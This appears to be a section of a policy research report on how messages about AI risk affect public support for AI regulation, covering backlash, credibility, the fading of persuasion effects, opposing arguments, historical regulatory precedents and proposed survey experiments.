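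Messages rarely backfire in experiments. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) showed more than 10,000 people corrections of misleading political claims on 52 issues, many chosen because they divided the parties. No correction made people believe the false claim more. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People who disliked the evidence still moved toward it, though only modestly.

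So mentioning extinction will probably have no effect, rather than turn Republicans against regulation as some campaigners fear. However, these experiments measured opinions about the subject, usually without linking it to a politician people disliked, and could not measure what opponents do in response. The backlash against an "FDA for AI" came from officials and executives, and it changed policy with no sign that public opinion had shifted.

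A message can also increase agreement while making people less willing to act. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the balanced statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points, but reading a hopeful or balanced statement lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Perhaps people who hear that the future is uncertain see less reason to hurry. About 43% said they intended to sign, but only around 3% did.

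### Losing credibility

A campaign could persuade people but make them less willing to listen to the next one. Researchers have studied this effect far less than reversals of opinion.

One threat is the label "doomer", which Koçak and colleagues say is commonly used for people who worry about existential risk. It groups someone who wants independent tests with someone who expects everyone to die. Research on other movements suggests that such stereotypes do harm. In studies published in 2013, Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people saw typical feminists and environmentalists as militant or eccentric, and were less willing to adopt the behaviour those activists promoted. A campaigner who doesn't fit the stereotype may therefore persuade more people with the same message.

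Warnings that don't come true are a bigger problem, because even a correct warning will often look wrong. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 10%, the decade will probably end without one, and people will remember whoever gave the warning as mistaken. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and critics still cite the episode as an example of hype.

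Tornado warnings offer some evidence of the harm false alarms can do. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. When the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. We can learn little about AI from the size of that effect, because people in those places hear warnings often and can check them within the hour, which is not true of AI. But the finding is still a good reason to avoid predicting disaster by a particular date. A forecast of disaster by 2027 becomes a false alarm if none has happened by then, so it is safer to say "Nobody has shown that this system is safe," which can stay true for years.

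People tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power. An executive who says his product could be dangerous also seems to be arguing against his own interest, unless the audience thinks the warning is an advertisement or a way to burden smaller rivals. David Sacks encouraged that suspicion in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Conservatives in the July dial tests were already unconvinced by executives' warnings. Campaigners who quote those executives may lose some trust, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

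### An experiment to separate the three outcomes

Researchers could test all this without inventing endorsements, because a Democrat, Jacobs, and a Republican, Maloy, both sponsor the SAFE AI Act. Everyone in the experiment would read about the bill. Each group except a control group would also read one message, with a catastrophic, present-harm, comparative, accountability or security framing. Within each group, a third would learn only that Jacobs sponsors the bill, a third only that Maloy does, and a third would see no sponsor. At the end, the researchers would tell everyone about all the sponsors.

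The effect on polarization would be:

effect on the gap = (effect among Democrats) − (effect among Republicans)

Backlash would show up as a negative effect within a group the researchers named in advance, such as Republicans who distrust federal agencies.

Such a study would need about 3,100 Democrats and 3,100 Republicans for each message, and as many again in the control group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations in a message's effect between the parties. That is four times as many people as it would need to detect an average effect of the same size. Testing five messages against one control group would take about 38,000 people, and comparing sponsors within each message would take more.

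The researchers could measure credibility by adding a second warning from the same campaign group on a new subject. Half the participants would first learn about a real forecast by the group that had failed. If they trusted the second warning less than the other participants did, the difference would show how much the failed forecast had reduced the group's credibility.

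## How long does support last once it is won?

A message can raise support in both parties without hurting its sender's credibility, but its effect can still fade before a legislature votes. No published experiment on AI-risk messages seems to have included a follow-up survey weeks or months later, so evidence on how quickly support fades has to come from studies of other topics.

### What remains after a month, and after ten

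A simple ratio describes the fading:

share retained = effect at the follow-up ÷ effect straight after the message

The message that raises support most in a same-day test may add less support than another by the time people vote. In a made-up example, a warning of catastrophe raises support for testing AI before release by 6 points on the day and 1.5 points a month later, while an account of a court case raises it by 4 points on the day and 2.4 a month later. The warning keeps 25% of its effect and the court case keeps 60%.

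*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) measured how long real opinion pieces changed readers' views. The researchers recruited about 3,570 Americans online and gave most of them one of five libertarian pieces, such as a case for a flat tax or a defence of Wall Street. The rest read nothing. Readers moved 0.4 to 0.9 points towards the writer's view on a seven-point scale. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it shrank little more by the thirtieth day.

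The researchers suggest that an article brings some considerations to the top of a reader's mind, an effect that fades within days, and also teaches the reader something, which lasts. Nobody has compared different framings on this point, but if the researchers are right, support won by an account of an AI incident or a company's internal documents should last longer than support won by a comparison with drug approval, which mostly reminds people of what they already know.

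Information doesn't stop the decay, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had chatbots and people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

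So the chatbots kept about 14% of their effect. That figure is uncertain, because the margin of error on the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or roughly 3% to 26% of the original. The conversations also had a median length of 14 minutes, which is far more attention than people usually give a leaflet. The two studies differ too much to combine into one curve, but a campaign that speaks to people once should probably expect to lose most of its gains within a year.

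In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami had reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Voters' support for a law against discrimination also held up after they saw an opposing advertisement. The canvassers had asked voters to recall a time when others judged them for being different, so voters did much of the thinking themselves. By contrast, Alan Gerber and colleagues found that television advertisements in a Texas governor's race had strong effects that mostly disappeared within about a week.

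Campaigns repeat their messages because the effects fade, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people meet a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. For AI, accountability and present-harm framings should therefore have an advantage, because people keep being reminded of these issues after a campaign's money runs out. A lawsuit produces hearings for years and an electricity bill arrives every month, whereas a warning about extinction mostly reaches people when somebody issues it again. This is an inference, and nobody has measured the advantage.

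Experiments can also miss persuasion that happened before they began. People who have heard a warning many times may already have changed their minds. If so, hearing it again in a study will have only a small effect that fades quickly. Some of the current majority support for AI rules could be a lasting result of earlier messages whose effects no experiment measured.

### When opponents answer

Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran the best-known experiments on counter-framing. In a 2007 study, people read arguments about a plan to limit urban growth or about a rally by a hate group. The researchers had tested beforehand which arguments people found strong. One strong argument moved opinion, but two strong arguments on opposite sides mostly cancelled out. A strong argument outweighed a weak one even when people read the weak one twice.

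A 2010 follow-up study tested what happens when days or weeks separate opposing messages. Most people gave more weight to whichever message they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. So a campaign that wins support early can lose it to opponents who advertise just before the vote.

In an experiment published in 2022, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that science articles about climate change made Americans' beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, including among Republicans. Both gains faded over the following weeks, and sceptical opinion pieces could eliminate them.

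When competing arguments cancel out, the threat to AI rules is smaller than it sounds, because opinion returns to where it started, and about eight in ten Americans already favour mandatory standards or testing. Opponents need arguments that push support below that level, and they use three most often.

The argument about competition with China has the most powerful backers. Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", a line quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Voters share part of this view. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly accepts that there is a race for AI dominance, and that people who know more about AI care more about winning it. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026),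 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it is important for the country to be the leader in AI.

But most voters seem to choose safety when they have to give something up. Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, most had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. The same voters wanted America to stay ahead and wanted to slow China down, so they were not indifferent to the race. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reported a similar ranking from a poll for a coalition of artists, who have their own dispute with AI companies.

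Polls like these are only a mild test. At least one study, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), ran a randomised experiment, in which messages about an arms race between the U.S. and China had little effect on opinion, with one exception. The experiment is old, though, and concerned rivalry between states rather than testing by developers.

The China argument may not need to persuade voters. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, says of Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, the argument can stop a law that most of the public wants, and polling on the argument will falsely reassure campaigners.

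*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) tested the argument about lost innovation more fully. It asked 1,202 adults to weigh five arguments for and five against requiring AI systems to pass a test before companies use them for decisions such as loans and hiring. The claim that caution would hurt innovation and forfeit many of AI's benefits convinced 60%, and 69% accepted that federal officials could build their own bias into the tests. As in the 2024 Maryland survey, most people still supported the rule, with 79% in favour.

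The survey had no group that saw only one side, so it can't show how far the objections lowered support. None of the five opposing arguments mentioned China. The result suggests that campaigners should prepare an answer to the objection about biased officials, which few of them seem to worry about. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, surveyed citizens in several European countries in April 2025 and found that they didn't want AI rules weakened either.

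The **lost cures** argument, that regulation delays medical advances, did badly in the only test of anything similar. Engagious played its focus groups an optimistic script against regulation, and participants did not believe its claims about rapidly improving health, longevity and food production. But a research firm testing a safety message wrote that script, and promises of long life for everyone are easy to doubt. It would be harder to doubt a patient who says that a delayed AI system would have found her tumour.

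The AIDS epidemic shows how strong that version can be. In October 1988 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. People were dying while they waited, and the agency could not dismiss the activists as lobbyists. In 1992 it opened a quicker route to approval for drugs against serious diseases. The activists had won faster approval, but the agency kept its power to refuse a drug.

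Opponents reduced support much more in California's 2012 vote on mandatory labels for genetically modified food. In a September poll, 61% of voters supported the labels and 25% opposed them. Opponents then spent about $46 million, much of it on warnings about grocery bills. In November the measure got 48.6% of the vote and failed. Some of the early support was probably shallow, as some support for AI testing may be, and a one-sentence counterargument in a poll would not have revealed that.

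Campaigners can raise and answer the opposing argument before anyone else does, which psychologists call inoculation. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation protected opinions about 0.22 standard deviations better than a purely supportive message did. For AI, that would mean bringing up China in the first conversation, probably together with an international agreement. Most of the conservative men in the Engagious groups who feared that nothing would bind China supported such an agreement.

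### Laws that outlast the alarm

Support for AI rules has survived one change of government, at least in polls. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares its 2025 results with a survey from March 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Support for testing before use went from 81% to 79%, and support for a treaty against autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74%. On testing, Republican support rose from 76% to 84% while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%, so people may be more willing to support regulation when their own party would carry it out. The comparison is rough because the earlier survey covered registered voters and the later one covered all adults.

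Whether a law survives is a different question, and only history can help with it.

| Case | Framing that prevailed | Trigger | What government created | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drugs, United States | Visible harm and companies to blame | Meat scandal (1906), poisonous medicine (1937), thalidomide (1962) | A regulator, later with power to refuse new drugs | Stronger powers than at the start |
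| Nuclear power, United States | Catastrophe | Three Mile Island (1979) | Stricter rules under an existing regulator | The rules, with weaker public opposition |
| Modified crops, Europe | Unknown effects and the right to choose | Mad cow disease and first imports (1996) | Approval, labelling and national bans | Very little cultivation |
| Banks, United States | Reckless companies | Financial crisis (2008) | Tighter supervision and a consumer agency | Partly undone from 2018 |

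American food and drug law took three disasters and 56 years to reach its modern form. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of Chicago's meatpackers, and in 1906 Congress banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs after decades of failed bills. Companies still didn't have to show that a medicine was safe. In 1937 a firm sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a toxic solvent, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize the product only because its name, "elixir", implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress required evidence of safety.

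Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Americans mostly escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill that grew out of an investigation into drug prices. In 1962 Congress passed a version that made companies prove their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was the harm it caused, not a lack of effect. Public alarm got the law passed, but the existing bill determined most of its contents.

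The bank rules began with at least as much anger. After the 2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put every bank with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. By 2018 the public had lost interest while the banks still cared about the rules, and Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties, though regulators could still apply some rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser approach had hampered its supervisors. Naming the guilty companies had helped to pass the law, but it did not keep the public paying attention to the thresholds.

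In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that reforms in the general interest are vulnerable because they spread small benefits over many people and put large costs on a few, who have a strong reason to try to undo them once public attention fades. A reform lasts if it changes who has power and gives new groups a reason to defend it. Airline deregulation survived because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and new airlines built their businesses around competition. The 1986 tax reform removed many special breaks, but it left Congress free to add new ones and gave no organised group a reason to oppose them.

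Drug regulation fits this account well. Large manufacturers profit from a system doctors rely on to judge which products to trust. When a Texas judge suspended the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone in 2023, hundreds of drug industry executives signed a letter defending the FDA's authority. European supermarkets that had promised to keep genetically modified ingredients out of their own brands built separate supply chains, which gave them investments to protect.

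For AI, this suggests asking who would lose money if a rule were repealed. If insurers set premiums by the results of independent tests, and hospitals and banks refuse to buy untested models, they will object to repeal long after voters have stopped thinking about the rule. A duty to file reports with a government office creates no such allies. But a rule with strong allies in industry may last because it suits them, which is again the problem of capture.

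These four cases can suggest explanations but can't prove them. This report includes them partly because they are famous, and they differ in their events, industries and political systems as well as in their framings. Drug companies might have come to accept regulation no matter how its supporters had argued for it in 1906.

### What dread leaves behind

The evidence that dread builds the most lasting opposition is weaker than it looks. That claim comes from a popular reading of nuclear power and modified crops, which also holds that dread doesn't produce the best-fitted rules. Gallup found that 44% of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2016 and 61% in 2025, although about half still don't want a plant nearby. The decline in reactor building that is attributed to dread had also begun for economic reasons. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, because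 costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

Germany's policy of closing its nuclear reactors outlasted public support for it. The government decided to close them all after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and closed the last three in April 2023. By then, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said the closure was wrong.

Modified crops were only partly a case of dread. On Paul Slovic's 1987 map of hazards, DNA technology scored far higher on unknown risk than on dread. European worry about modified food also seems to have become less urgent. In 2010, 66% of Eurobarometer respondents said they worried about it. In 2019, 27% picked it when asked to choose their main food concerns from a list, though the change of question accounts for much of that drop. Even so, most member states used a 2015 law to ban cultivation, and it took until December 2025 for negotiators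 to agree to exempt many gene-edited plants from the older rules.

The half about badly fitted rules has better support. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, through air pollution, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Europe grows almost no genetically modified crops but imports millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed, and shops don't have to label meat from animals that ate it. This would be a large gap in the rules if the crops were dangerous, but in 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that food from them was less safe to eat than food from conventional crops.

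Some of the rules that followed the Three Mile Island accident closely fitted the problem. Investigators found badly trained operators and confusing control rooms, and regulators then demanded better training, better instruments and evacuation plans. Public fear put pressure on regulators to act, but they drew on the investigation to decide what to require. If a campaign frightens people about AI without proposing a specific rule, it leaves that choice to others, who may pick something easy to see, such as a ban on data centres in one state.

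How much this matters depends on the goal. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence need public opposition more than fine detail, so nuclear power is an encouraging precedent for them. Anyone who wants developers to keep building under supervision needs the public to trust the tests, which fear alone won't achieve.

### A panel that hears both sides

An experiment could settle much of this for AI. Researchers would first ask people about a specific rule, such as independent testing before release, and a week or so later assign them at random to a catastrophic, present-harm, comparative or accountability message, or to an unrelated text. Two weeks after that, half of each group would hear the best case against the rule, covering China, innovation and cures, preferably from people who believe it. Everyone would answer again six months later. The number to look for is:

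surviving effect = (support after the message and the opposing case) − (support after the opposing case alone)

Another group could hear both sides on the same day, as respondents do in existing polls. If the message held up better in that group than in the one with a two-week gap, those polls would be overstating how well support lasts. The survey should also measure where respondents rank AI among other issues and how many letters they send to representatives, since agreement may well last longer than willingness to act.

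The size of such a study depends mostly on how fast the effects fade. Suppose a message moves opinion by 0.20 standard deviations and half of that effect survives, as with the newspaper articles. If people's first and last answers correlate at 0.6, researchers need about 1,000 people per group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining effect. Hackenburg and colleagues got about 69% of their participants back, so a study with ten groups would have to start with roughly 15,000 people. If only 14% of the effect survives, as in their conversations, the study would have to start with about 186,000.

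Nobody is likely to pay for that. A more practical study would repeat each message monthly, as a real campaign would, and check whether repetition keeps the effect large enough to measure. It could survey the same people again after a new American president takes office in January 2029, when some of them will have seen their party gain or lose control of whoever does the testing.
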